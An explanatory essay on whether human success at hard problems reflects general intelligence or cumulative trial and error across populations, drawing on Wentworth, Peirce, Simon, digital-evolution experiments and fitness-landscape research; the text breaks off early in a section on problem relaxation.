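# Does Human Success on Hard Problems Show General Intelligence, or Trial and Error Spread Across Many People?

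## The argument from the size of the search

General intelligence is the ability to solve a very wide range of problems, including kinds the solver has never met. Humans seem to be the obvious example, since one species has worked out how to farm, navigate by the stars and split the atom. One account of how they do it is that each person has a broad capacity for working things out, which produces science and technology. The other is that people try many things, copy whatever works and teach it to their children, so most of the ability lies in the population and its inherited technique. Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" to mean knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, call a connected population a "collective brain" because they see the population as what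 innovates.

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" more narrowly, for a statistical factor called g. They extract it from test scores, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Since g describes differences between people, it could be just as large among good copiers as among original thinkers, so it does not show which of the two accounts is right.

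Will Pearson asked on the forum LessWrong in March 2024 whether a generally intelligent person is better at solving problems or better at absorbing what society already knows about solving them. Pearson leaned toward the second explanation. People of the Stone Age had the same general mental architecture as people today but could solve far fewer problems, and Pearson attributed the difference to education and access to information. On that view, nobody should count on a clever learner, human or artificial, to get far beyond what its society knows, and new ideas might come slowly and take immense luck.

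John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents and AI alignment, replied that brute-force search is exponentially intractable, so ten billion people doing it are hardly better off than one. Brute-force search means trying candidate solutions with no information about which are likelier to work, and learning nothing from the failures. Since people do solve hard problems, Wentworth inferred that some real general intelligence is at work. He conceded that this intelligence may be distributed across people, with no one holding all of it, and that memetic transmission, the spread of ideas and techniques by copying and teaching, may still be the bottleneck on what people achieve.

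### How a search space grows

A search space is the set of everything one could try. A lock with one dial numbered 0 to 9 has ten possible settings, a lock with two dials has a hundred, and a lock with ten dials has ten billion. Each dial is a dimension, an independent feature of a solution that the searcher can vary. The search space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because n dimensions with k options each give kⁿ candidates.

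Practical problems have far more variables than a combination lock has dials. Wentworth worked through several such problems in *everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization*, one of two essays on which his argument rests. Even a small footbridge has thousands of variables, counting the size and material of every beam and rivet, and a large bridge has millions. A person can choose a soap by trying every brand, but someone who tries to design a bridge by testing random designs one after another will never finish. With a hundred thousand variables and only two options for each, there are more possible designs than electrons in the universe.

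The other essay, *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, applies the same idea to knowledge. Wentworth imagines early scientists who want to know what sets the speed of a sled on a slope. The weight of the sled might matter, or the angle of the hill, but so might the phase of the moon, a curse, or the feet of foxes running through the woods. There are billions of possible variables. By playing around, the scientists find that they get the same speed every time if they control about a dozen. Someone choosing twelve variables blindly from a billion would face roughly 2 × 10⁹⁹ possible sets, which gives some idea of how far the scientists have narrowed the search.

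The success in the sled story also depended partly on how the world is structured, though. Wentworth called it the central empirical finding of science that a small set of variables usually screens off all the rest. If everything acted directly on everything else, even the cleverest scientist would get nowhere. So when people succeed in a search space that looks vast, it may be partly because the problem was easier than a list of its variables suggested, although someone still had to find the right dozen variables.

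### What a population can cover

Suppose ten billion people, rather more than are now alive, each make one try a second for 250 years, about the time since James Watt's first commercial steam engines. They never stop, and no two tries are the same. One person makes about 8 × 10⁹ tries, or 2³³, about enough to test every combination of 33 yes-or-no choices. All ten billion together make about 8 × 10¹⁹, or 2⁶⁶, enough for 66 choices. Multiplying the number of people by ten billion therefore adds only 33 choices, and even the whole group could not test every version of a design with 100.

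| Yes-or-no choices in the design | Possible designs | Time for one person to try them all | Time for ten billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 272 years | under one second |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 35,000 years | under two minutes |
| 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 trillion years | 234 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 4 trillion years |

Multiplying the number of searchers by N lets them cover log₂N more yes-or-no choices. Doubling the world's population adds one choice, and making every try a thousand times faster adds about ten. These gains are negligible for a footbridge with thousands of variables, so Wentworth's "hardly better off than one" is fair in that case.

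It is less fair in the middle of the table. With 40 choices the crowd finishes in under two minutes, where the single searcher needs 35,000 years. A population could therefore solve some problems by blind trying that would defeat any of its members, and an observer who saw only the results might take it for a brilliant one. (The assumption of one try a second is very generous. A try at a bridge, a crop or a drug takes months or years, which moves the whole band of such problems downwards.)

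How many real problems fall within that band depends on how rare working solutions are, which the size of the space does not determine. If one design in 2⁴⁰ works, blind searchers need about 2⁴⁰ tries on average to find one, whether the design has 50 dimensions or 5,000. A reader of *everyday lessons* made a similar point, arguing that blind guessing can work well when the searcher does not need a very good solution, and that engineers mostly look for a design that will do, not for the best one. Wentworth replied that someone looking for an acceptable solution runs the same search and merely stops earlier. That describes the procedure correctly, but stopping earlier may cut the number of tries from 2⁴⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰. The argument therefore works only if acceptable solutions are very rare, and a large space does not guarantee that. Few would doubt that acceptable bridge designs are very rare, but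 it is much less clear that designs for a slightly better fish-hook are.

### The inference in steps

The generator is whatever produces the candidates, whether a mutation, a person's idea, or a computer program. The selection step is whatever determines which candidates survive and spread.

1. The hard problems that people face have exponentially large search spaces, in which working solutions are very rare.
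2. Blind sampling does not find rare solutions in spaces of that size, however many people take part.
3. People do find such solutions.
4. So the generator beats chance: it produces good candidates more often than blind sampling would.
5. So the generator is general: it beats chance over a very wide range of problems, including new kinds.

The last two claims are separate and need separate tests. Claim 4 follows from the first three only if blind sampling is the sole alternative to a good generator. Cumulative selection is another alternative. It is trial and error that keeps each partial success and makes the next change to it. Eyes evolved this way from random mutations, and the table above doesn't apply to cumulative selection. The strength of the argument therefore depends a lot on whether a problem is decomposable, meaning that people can solve and test its parts more or less separately.

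Claim 5 does not follow from claim 4. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, picked strong moves from a space of possible games too large for any machine to search blindly, yet it could only play chess. A heuristic is a rule that steers a search towards promising candidates without guaranteeing success. A society with ten thousand narrow heuristics, one for each trade, would beat chance in all of those trades but might be helpless with a problem outside them. Only success with new kinds of problem would show that the generator is general.

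### Older versions of the same thought

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce made a similar argument about science in *Guessing*, an essay published in *The Hound & Horn*. He estimated that there are a million million or more hypotheses that a "fantastic being" might try for any given phenomenon, too many for any being to hit on the right one by pure chance. Yet Galileo and other masters of science reached true theories after few wrong guesses, and Peirce rejected the idea that they were merely lucky. He surmised that the human mind developed under the influence of the laws of nature and for that reason "naturally thinks somewhat after nature's pattern".

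A million million is about 2⁴⁰, the second row of the table, so ten billion people each making a guess every second could quickly make that many guesses. Peirce's argument depends more on the *few wrong guesses*. Galileo's generation did not have billions of physicists, and it did not make a million million tries. Peirce was comparing the number of tries that blind search would need with the number that people made. This comparison states claim 4 better than the size of the space alone, because historians can look for the tries people made.

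In the same essay, Peirce compared guesses in science to the variations between parent and offspring in Darwin's theory, and refused to believe that either arose by chance. He was wrong about the variations. Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, yet selection among them produced humans from the simplest organisms, crossing what Peirce called an ocean. The argument that a search must have been directed because it got so far has therefore failed at least once, in the case that most closely resembles this one.

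Peirce used the word "abduction" for reasoning that proposes a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. The philosopher K. T. Fann objected in 1970 that Peirce's defense of abduction was circular, since the claim that the mind has an affinity with nature is itself a hypothesis and only abduction could have produced it. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, agree that the defense is circular but deny that the circle is vicious. On their reading, Peirce first guesses that people are good at guessing and then tests that guess, like any other, by induction against the history of science. If they are right, Peirce's case depends on the historical record. Wentworth's case depends on it too, because arithmetic about search spaces cannot establish that people succeed or how many attempts they needed.

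Wentworth's more immediate forerunner was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI and rationality who started LessWrong. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky (2007) discussed the story that a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted general relativity, and Einstein said he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thought this less arrogant than it sounds, and explained why by measuring evidence in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of candidate hypotheses. Picking one hypothesis out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits, so a test that supplies only 20 bits leaves around a hundred candidates. Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence when the equations first occurred to him, or he would have had the wrong equations. Wentworth later made the same argument about medical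 trials in a comment under *everyday lessons*, saying that a randomised trial supplies only the last few bits, and that most of the evidence has already gone into picking a treatment worth the cost of a trial.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky with a short version of the argument for trial and error across many people. He said that most theorists believe their theory is right and most are wrong, so Einstein might have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Another reader added that for every Einstein who bet on differential geometry, there may have been dozens or hundreds of physicists who bet on some other branch of mathematics, and nobody tells their story.

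The table's arithmetic can quantify Hanson's point. If N people each guess blindly and historians remember the one who was right, the crowd has contributed log₂N bits of luck. Three hundred rivals contribute about eight bits. If a hypothesis takes 27 bits to find, somebody had to get the other 19 from evidence or inherited knowledge. The objection is sound, and any fair test of a great discovery should account for the failures, but it has limited force unless there were many millions of them.

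### From better than chance to general

Wentworth drew the inference himself in November 2021, in the comments under his essay *Why Study Physics?* (2021). The essay is about informal methods that physicists used for decades or even centuries before mathematicians proved them sound. One example is Fourier methods, which break a complicated function into simple waves. Wentworth observed that physicists could check their results against experiment, but that the hard part was knowing which answer to check.

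A reader asked whether such methods would work outside physics, in fields where checking is impossible or very expensive, since they might succeed in physics only because physical evidence eventually exposes the mistakes. Wentworth answered that finding anything as useful as Fourier methods by brute-force guessing would take an exponentially large search, and that this had probably never happened. Whatever produced Fourier methods must therefore find true and useful things more often than chance would.

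The reader was not persuaded, arguing that Fourier methods stayed in use because they kept working, and that there was probably a good deal of "initial fiddling" before physicists got them to work decently. This is cumulative selection. Wentworth's reply rules out a physicist who writes down random formulas until one of them is Fourier's, but not a long line of physicists and mathematicians who each altered something that half worked. Neither side offered the information needed to tell the two apart, which is what the fiddling looked like, how many attempts it took and how good each new attempt was.

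In the same comment, Wentworth gave a second reason, the closest he came there to an argument for generality. He said physicists have successfully applied their methods in biology, economics and psychology, while biologists have not done the same in physics. He retold a biologist's joke that physicists are like gunslingers who ride into a field, shoot holes in its theories and ride off again. Readers disputed this reason too. One said the usual joke is about physicists who *think* they can do this. The reader who had asked the original question pointed out that living things are made of physical parts but the reverse does not hold, so methods should move mostly from physics to biology, regardless of what physicists know or how they think. Even if Wentworth is right about the record, it would show that people trained in one discipline can use its tools in neighbouring ones. That is some generality,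 but much less than the ability to solve new kinds of problem at large. It also leaves open how much of their approach the physicists invented and how much they learned from their teachers.

In January 2025, Wentworth answered the rival view in a parenthesis in a long essay on what the alignment problem is. He counted an agent as generally intelligent if it can deal with an unusually broad range of subproblems as they arise, including kinds it has never encountered. People often told him that no such thing exists, and that humans just learn "a giant pile of specialized heuristics" by repeated trial and by copying one another. He called this model basically wrong, or at least incomplete, and gave two kinds of evidence. The first was the argument from the size of the search. People live in a very high-dimensional environment and learn far too efficiently to be using anything close to brute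 force. The second was that researchers already know of some general-purpose methods for generating heuristics, which at least proves that such methods exist.

He concluded only that humans must have "at least some" general intelligence beyond an arbitrary pile of heuristics. He did not say how much, and he did not deny that they have those heuristics too. A reader could accept his conclusion and still hold that nine-tenths of an engineer's daily work is inherited routine. His wording is also ambiguous, since learning by trial and copying need not be "relatively brute-force", as he put it, if each learner starts from what the last one left behind.

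### One mind or many

A reader of the 2025 essay cited research on cultural evolution, including Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* and Cecilia Heyes's *Cognitive Gadgets*. The reader suggested that the efficiency might come from a society that accumulates and passes on specialised mental tools, while individuals have little general intelligence of their own. Wentworth found it entirely plausible that the right unit to study is a culture, a society or humanity as a whole. But the same argument then applies to the society. It must be doing something besides trying heuristics by brute force and spreading the ones that work, or it could not be as efficient as it is.

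This reply is decisive against copying in the plain sense, because copying spreads the benefits of a discovery but does not help bring it about. A tribe that needs 2¹⁰⁰ blind tries to find a good bow needs just as many if its members are excellent imitators. The reply is weaker against a society whose members copy a poor bow with small changes and then copy the better versions, because their tries no longer start from nothing. Another reader, under *everyday lessons*, had gone further and argued that even the rules people use to narrow down a choice, such as asking an experienced friend or looking in a cookbook, are things humanity has been trying out for millennia. Wentworth granted that random search has a place inside the steps of such reasoning, but denied that it explains how people decide where to look.

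That leaves three positions for the evidence to distinguish. The first is that people generate ideas without foresight, and success comes entirely from selecting the ideas that work and passing them on. Pure brute force would take more tries than people make on hard problems, so defenders of this position need the version in which partial successes are kept. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related proposal in 1960, that creativity requires blind variation and selective retention. Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* observed that more than half a century of argument had not settled whether Campbell was right. Simonton suspected that neither side had defined its terms, and proposed describing each idea by how likely it was to occur to the person, how useful it proved, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. Because that prior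 knowledge comes in degrees, the search for ideas can be partly blind, and much of the evidence may turn out to concern how blind it is.

Another position is that people solve hard problems through individual general intelligence. If so, a person who faces a new kind of problem with nobody to copy should solve it in far fewer tries than random guessing would take, and this should hold across unrelated fields. Wentworth's concession about transmission matters here because individuals might have plenty of general intelligence even if the spread of ideas limited what they achieved. A finding that small or isolated populations fall behind would therefore not count against this position on its own.

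The remaining explanation is general intelligence in the group, which Wentworth allowed for in 2024 and again in 2025. It is the hardest to identify because, like blind trying plus copying, it places the ability in the population and predicts that large, well-connected populations will do better. The two explanations differ on the quality of a group's new attempts. If these are no better than random changes to its old ones, copying and selection are enough to explain its success. The intelligence belongs to the group if its new attempts are reliably better than random changes and no member working alone could have produced them.

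## Trial and error that keeps partial successes

People who try things and copy whatever works usually start from something that already works. A canoe-builder starts from last year's canoe, changes the bow a little, and goes back to the old shape if the new one takes on water. The neighbours copy the canoe that handles best, and their children start from that one. This process, called cumulative selection, produced eyes and wings from random mutations without intelligence, so perhaps it could also have produced hunting bows, ploughs and steam engines from guesses no better than random.

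Wentworth agrees that partial successes matter in evolution. In his essay on high-dimensional optimization, he argued that a lineage drifting through hundreds of thousands of possible mutations would never arrive at an eye by chance, and that the small advantages of partial eyes bias evolution in the right direction. The disagreement is therefore about how far trial and error can get when it keeps partial successes, and about which human problems offer them.

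### A safe that clicks

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used the example of a safe to show how much partial successes can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. A blind searcher would try about half of them on average, 5 × 10¹⁹, before the door opened. But if the safe were faulty and each dial clicked at its correct setting, the searcher could set one dial at a time, with about 50 tries for each, and open the safe after about 500 tries.

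Ten billion people each making one try a second would take about 158 years to make 5 × 10¹⁹ tries. One person working at the same rate would need a little over eight minutes to open the clicking safe. The clicks cut the work by a factor of 10¹⁷, while the extra people cut the time by a factor of 10¹⁰ at most. Adding a dial multiplies the work by 100 on the silent safe but adds only 50 tries on the clicking one.

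Using the clicks takes no cleverness. Someone could open the safe by repeatedly turning a random dial to a random new setting, learning only how many dials are now right, and undoing any change that lowers that number. If every dial starts out wrong, this takes about 2,900 tries on average, which is still less than an hour. The changes are random, like mutations, and all the information comes from the number of correct dials. So a searcher can succeed in an enormous space with a generator no better than chance, and Wentworth's inference from success to a good generator fails for problems like the clicking safe.

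Many real problems probably lie between the two safes. If a click comes only when a whole group of dials is right, the searcher has to try that group's combinations without feedback along the way.

| What produces a click | Average number of tries | Time for one person | Time for ten billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct dial | 500 | 8 minutes | about a second |
| Each correct pair | 25,000 | 7 hours | about a second |
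| Each correct group of five | 10¹⁰ | 317 years | about a second |
| Only the full set of ten | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 trillion years | 158 years |

The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of dials that must be correct at once. With groups of five, nobody could open the safe alone in a lifetime, but a large population that shared its results would open it almost immediately.

### Two watchmakers

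Simon's better-known illustration is about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

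Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is a one in a hundred chance that a call interrupts him. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora needs 111 uninterrupted runs of ten parts, and each attempt at a run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. His estimate was a little rough because it counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts reach the full ten parts. The expected number of additions for an unbroken run of n parts is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01. That gives 2.3 million additions for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. A watch with twice as many parts would take Hora about twice as long and Tempus more than 20,000 times as long.

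Simon told readers not to take the number seriously, since his assumptions about how parts come together were unrealistic. He wanted to establish that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. Nobody has to intend the result, because combinations that happen to be stable persist and become material for the next stage.

Simon then applied the idea to people. In the search for a proof, a partial result that shows recognisable progress plays the same role as a stable subassembly. All human problem solving, he wrote, involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". His selectivity included heuristics, which make people's guesses better than chance, so he was not claiming that people succeed by blind trial and copying. He denied that people need any process more sophisticated than evolution's, but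 that is compatible with their guesses being much less blind than mutations.

Both illustrations depend on a problem that can be divided into largely independent parts. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect one another only weakly. He described a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls but contain cubicles with thin partitions. The temperature evens out inside each room within hours, while differences between rooms last for days, so each room can be treated separately over a few hours. Simon granted that hardly any conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature. He argued that hierarchies are found in nature because, among possible complex forms, they are the ones that have had time to evolve.

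If people can only build things that divide into workable pieces, a list of human achievements will contain only such things, no matter how many other problems people failed to solve. The solved problems are therefore a biased sample, and on average their solutions were easier to find by search than the number of variables suggests.

### Evolving a function when simpler ones pay

The safe and the watches are thought experiments, but researchers have also run cumulative selection on computers. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. Each program was a string of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. Every population began with 3,600 identical copies of an ancestor that had 50 instructions and could copy itself but do nothing else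 useful.

The researchers watched for a function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had only one built-in logical operation, NAND, which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, coordinated with input and output instructions. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

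In 50 populations, programs earned extra processing time for performing EQU or any of eight simpler functions. The reward doubled with each extra NAND a function needed, from a factor of 2 for the simplest to 32 for EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. It never evolved in 50 other populations that were rewarded only for EQU. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more programs, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to stay smaller and their generations were shorter. In total, they tested about a billion programs without success. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so both groups tested only a negligible fraction of them.

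No particular simpler function was essential. Lenski and his team withdrew the rewards for one or two of them at a time, in 36 combinations, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. In one population that they traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. Of those changes, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The change just before EQU had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared too. Evidently, a population can sometimes get past a small loss of fitness.

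Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly such steps. This is a good defense of evolutionary theory, but it doesn't settle much about human invention, because the experimenters set the rewards themselves. A similar explanation of the steam engine has to show that its simpler forerunners were worth having and that people could tell they were.

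### Building circuits out of circuits

Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated how new technologies are built from earlier ones in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). Their historical example was radio. In 1912 engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with existing components to make an amplifier, which made the oscillator possible, and these led to transmitters, receivers and broadcasting. The simulation combined logic circuits at random, starting from a single NAND gate. At each step the program joined between 2 and 12 existing circuits and compared the results with a list of needs, such as adding or comparing binary numbers. If a new circuit met a need better than any earlier one, or equally well with fewer parts, the program kept it and could use it as a component from then on.

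Given a list of needs that led towards adders, the program took at most 64,000 steps to produce a circuit for adding two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit of that size has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and could perform any of more than 10^177,554 functions. It helped that the program gave partial credit. For example, one circuit on the way to a two-digit adder got the two high-order digits of the sum right and the lowest digit wrong, and the program later added circuitry that corrected the mistake.

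The system also failed easily. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, a circuit that adds two digits and a carry, from the list of needs, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. A longer, more varied list slowed the program, and some runs took over 675,000 steps to reach a four-digit adder. The program often never reached goals that were complicated functions chosen at random, and random functions were also of little use for building other circuits. It worked best when large circuits repeat the pattern of small ones, as adders do.

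Arthur and Polak acknowledged that inventors rarely combine components at random and that nobody gives them a list of needs. Their model is still closer to cumulative culture than Lenski's, because all later inventions can use every earlier success. It shows that generating candidate inventions can take very little intelligence if the needs happen to form a sequence of manageable steps. A person who regularly solved problems without such a sequence would be doing something this program could not.

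### How much selection can learn in a generation

We can also measure selection in bits, as Yudkowsky did with the evidence for a theory. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, or three bits. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used similar reasoning to set an upper limit on how much evolution can achieve. Even at one bit per generation, a process can find a design as rare as one in 2⁴⁰⁰ in 400 generations, or about 10,000 years for humans.

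The physicist David MacKay estimated that a population with mutation alone gains up to roughly one bit per generation. With recombination, in which offspring mix the genes of two parents, it can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of a million bits, that is about a thousand bits per generation. Mixing makes the offspring differ in their number of good bits by roughly √G, so keeping the better half raises the average by about as much. Yudkowsky later added a note to his essay because a simulation of a sexually reproducing population had failed to match his ceiling. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of information the population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as it does in MacKay's analysis.

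MacKay's result assumes that fitness is additive, meaning that each good bit contributes the same amount whatever the other bits are, as in the example of the clicking safe. When a gene's value depends on many others, mixing two successful genomes can break up the combinations that made them successful, and the gain may be much smaller. Still, the comparison suggests why culture could improve faster than a simple chain of copying and tinkering. Someone can learn from one neighbour how to shape an arrowhead and from another how to fix feathers, and then make a better arrow than either of them.

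### What a score can hide

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours selection can produce with feasible resources. In the model that Valiant (2006), in *Evolvability*, set out, an organism meets conditions described by n yes-or-no variables. An ideal function f gives the best response to every condition x, either +1 or −1, and the organism responds according to its current rule r. Its performance is

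Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

where D(x) is how often condition x occurs. A perfect rule scores 1 and a rule that is always wrong scores −1. Each generation can test only a limited number of variants on a limited number of experiences. A class of functions counts as evolvable if, from any starting rule, mutation and selection get close to a perfect score while population size and number of generations grow only polynomially with n, that is, no faster than some fixed power of n.

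Valiant proved that simple conjunctions, such as "respond when it is both warm and wet", are evolvable when all conditions are equally common. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one variable, so with n variables there are only about n² variants of a rule to test at each step. Some of these variants score visibly better than the current rule.

Parity functions, by contrast, offer no partial successes for selection to keep. One example is the rule to respond when an odd number of variables 1, 3 and 4 are on. An organism that attends to 1 and 3 but overlooks 4 will be right exactly half the time, the same as one that attends to none of them, so selection can't favor it for being closer to the rule. Valiant proved that evolving arbitrary parity functions takes exponentially many generations or an exponentially large population.

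Yet a learner can work out parity functions from examples. Each example gives an equation about which variables matter, and with 100 variables, a little over a hundred suitable examples are usually enough to solve the equations by algebra. Selection cannot do this because it responds only to the total score. This is one of the clearest formal differences between selection and reasoning. It also suggests looking for cases where people have solved problems in which a nearly correct answer scores no better than a badly wrong one.

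However, the proof covers only a single phase of selection for one behaviour. Arthur and Polak's program built an eight-input parity circuit, which detects whether an odd number of its inputs are on. The program's list of needs included smaller versions of the same function, starting with two inputs, and these were useful in themselves. So selection may be able to solve a problem in several stages that it cannot solve in one, provided each stage produces something useful.

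### Climbs that take too long

Biologists often picture selection as climbing on a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. Genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours, and a local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. The traditional worry is that a population will get stuck on a low peak. Artem Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, raised the less familiar worry that a population may not reach any peak in a reasonable time.

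Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K others. He proved that even with K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. In 2019 he extended this work to landscapes with only one peak. On one of these, a population with 120 variable genes that took one uphill step per second would need more time to reach the top than has passed since the Big Bang.

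How quickly improvements lead to a local peak depends greatly on how the genes interact. These interactions can be drawn as a network, with a line between two genes whenever the state of one decides whether a change in the other helps or harms. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons reported in *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints to understand the complexity of local search* (2019) that if the lines form no loops, any sequence of improvements reaches a local peak in a small number of moves.

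These are worst cases, and *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) warned against drawing conclusions about nature from them, since nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature or exist there at all. The result also matters less to people than it may seem, because a population that never reaches the peak can keep improving. Someone who wants a better plough doesn't care that the best possible plough is billions of years away, unless the improvements along the way are too small to notice.

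### Landscapes measured in bacteria

Biologists can now measure small landscapes instead of assuming their shape. In 2006 Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene that protects against antibiotics. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them, but one such order is enough for selection to accumulate all five mutations.

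Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* describes a much larger measurement by Andrei Papkou and Andreas Wagner at the University of Zurich. Their team made more than 260,000 variants of *E. coli* that differed at nine positions in one gene, and grew them with the antibiotic trimethoprim. They found hundreds of fitness peaks, but populations seldom got stuck on the low ones, and about 75% could reach clinically relevant resistance one mutation at a time. The high peaks had such wide slopes that many variants were already on one. The result holds for one drug dose and one temperature, and changing either would change the landscape.

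Extra dimensions can even help a population climb. Srivastava and colleagues reported that allowing more variants at each position opens detours around valleys. But a population may not take them. In one family of model landscapes, allowing more variants per position created more uphill routes to the highest peak but lowered the chance of ending up there.

Measured landscapes make it harder to argue that ruggedness alone defeats selection, but they show little about very large problems. Nine positions with four possible letters each give 262,144 genotypes. The Zurich team could test practically all of them, so brute force would have found the best one too. No laboratory can test every variant of a whole gene, and selection that works across nine positions might behave differently across thousands.

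### What random steps cost

In the same essay, Wentworth also directly criticized step-by-step trial and error. He compared it to how *E. coli* finds food, by swimming in a random direction and continuing if the food gets more concentrated. On a slope in n dimensions, only one of n perpendicular directions leads downhill, so a searcher who takes a step in each direction takes only one useful step. About half the effort is wasted in two dimensions and about 99.9% in a thousand. If a bridge has one failing strut, a builder who changes struts at random would probably alter hundreds or thousands of sound ones first.

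One reader pointed out that a bacterium moving in a random direction changes every coordinate a little, and that in n dimensions about 1/√n of such a step goes the right way on average. In a thousand dimensions, that is 3% rather than 0.1%. Wentworth agreed with the mathematics but thought it seldom applies, because it requires the effort of a step to depend on the distance travelled, as it does in swimming, and real problems have no natural common scale for distances along their different dimensions. Another reader observed that about half of all small random steps lead downhill, whatever the number of dimensions. Wentworth answered that this ignores how far downhill they lead.

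Even on Wentworth's figures, the time that random steps take grows in proportion to the number of dimensions rather than exponentially, so a large group can make up for it by dividing the work. Suppose a bridge has 1,000 yes-or-no choices, all wrong at first, each of which can be corrected independently. A lone builder who changes one choice at random every year, and keeps the change if it helps, needs about 7,500 years. A thousand builders who each test a different choice, and combine all the changes that worked, need one year. If they could copy only one whole bridge each year, they would correct one choice at a time and need a thousand years, which is why mixing changes from different bridges matters so much in MacKay's calculation. With a safe that gives no sign of partial success, a thousand searchers can handle only about ten more yes-or-no choices than one searcher can in the same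 time.

Real bridges are harder to improve by trial and error because their parts interact, a bridge that stands gives little sign of which beams are too heavy, and every test is expensive. Similarly, in Valiant's model, an improvement can influence selection only if it is large enough to tell apart from chance.

Wentworth also argued that local search cannot reach the best solutions if they lie in deep, narrow wells surrounded by hills. Methods that start with large random changes and then make smaller ones can get over a few bumps, but they still need a broad basin around the solution. He is right, and this limits the reply that engineers settle for good enough. Someone can stop halfway down a broad slope with a usable design, but there may be nothing usable outside a narrow well. How often human problems take each form is an empirical question. The reader who defended good-enough solutions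 observed that aircraft designers tend to keep to designs that others have thoroughly vetted, because their margins of error are so tight. This suggests that in some fields people mostly stay on slopes they know.

### What the number of tries can still show

The number of candidates therefore rules out blind one-shot search on hard problems, even by ten billion people. It doesn't rule out cumulative selection where a problem can be split into parts, partial successes are worth keeping, and tests take little time or effort. Designing a fish-hook seems to fit these conditions fairly well, since a fisherman can change the barb or the curve separately and see the effect within weeks. A proof that fails until its last step fits them badly, unless mathematicians can recognise progress along the way. Someone also has to work out how to divide the problem, and neither Simon's safe example nor the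 simulations explain how people do that.

We can learn more from the number of tries than from the number of candidates, because even cumulative selection needs a minimum number of tries. A test with two outcomes supplies at most one bit of information. Simon's safe has 10²⁰ combinations, or about 66 bits, so even with the clicks, someone who tests one dial at a time and has no other information can't reliably open it in fewer than 67 tries. Someone who regularly opened such safes in ten tries must have known a good deal about the combinations beforehand.

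## What makes people's guesses better than chance

People who solve a hard problem in few tries could owe their head start to teachers, instinct, or thinking about the problem itself. Wentworth emphasises the thinking. In his view, people work out the requirements any good plan must meet, which rules out most plans before anyone has thought of them. He denies that people mostly come up with whole plans and discard the bad ones.

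Wentworth's everyday example is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper must have enough time, be near a shop, and get the frozen food home before it melts. A busy shopper looks at his calendar, finds only a few slots that are long enough, picks one, and then chooses whichever shop is closest to where he will be. Wentworth calls time a taut constraint here, because it rules out most plans, and location a slack one. The shopper never compares complete plans and may not think about the exact route until he leaves.

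### Problem relaxation

The shopper is using a technique called problem relaxation, in which a searcher first ignores most of a problem's many constraints and solves the easier problem that remains. The searcher then uses that answer to guide the search for a full solution, gradually putting the other constraints back.

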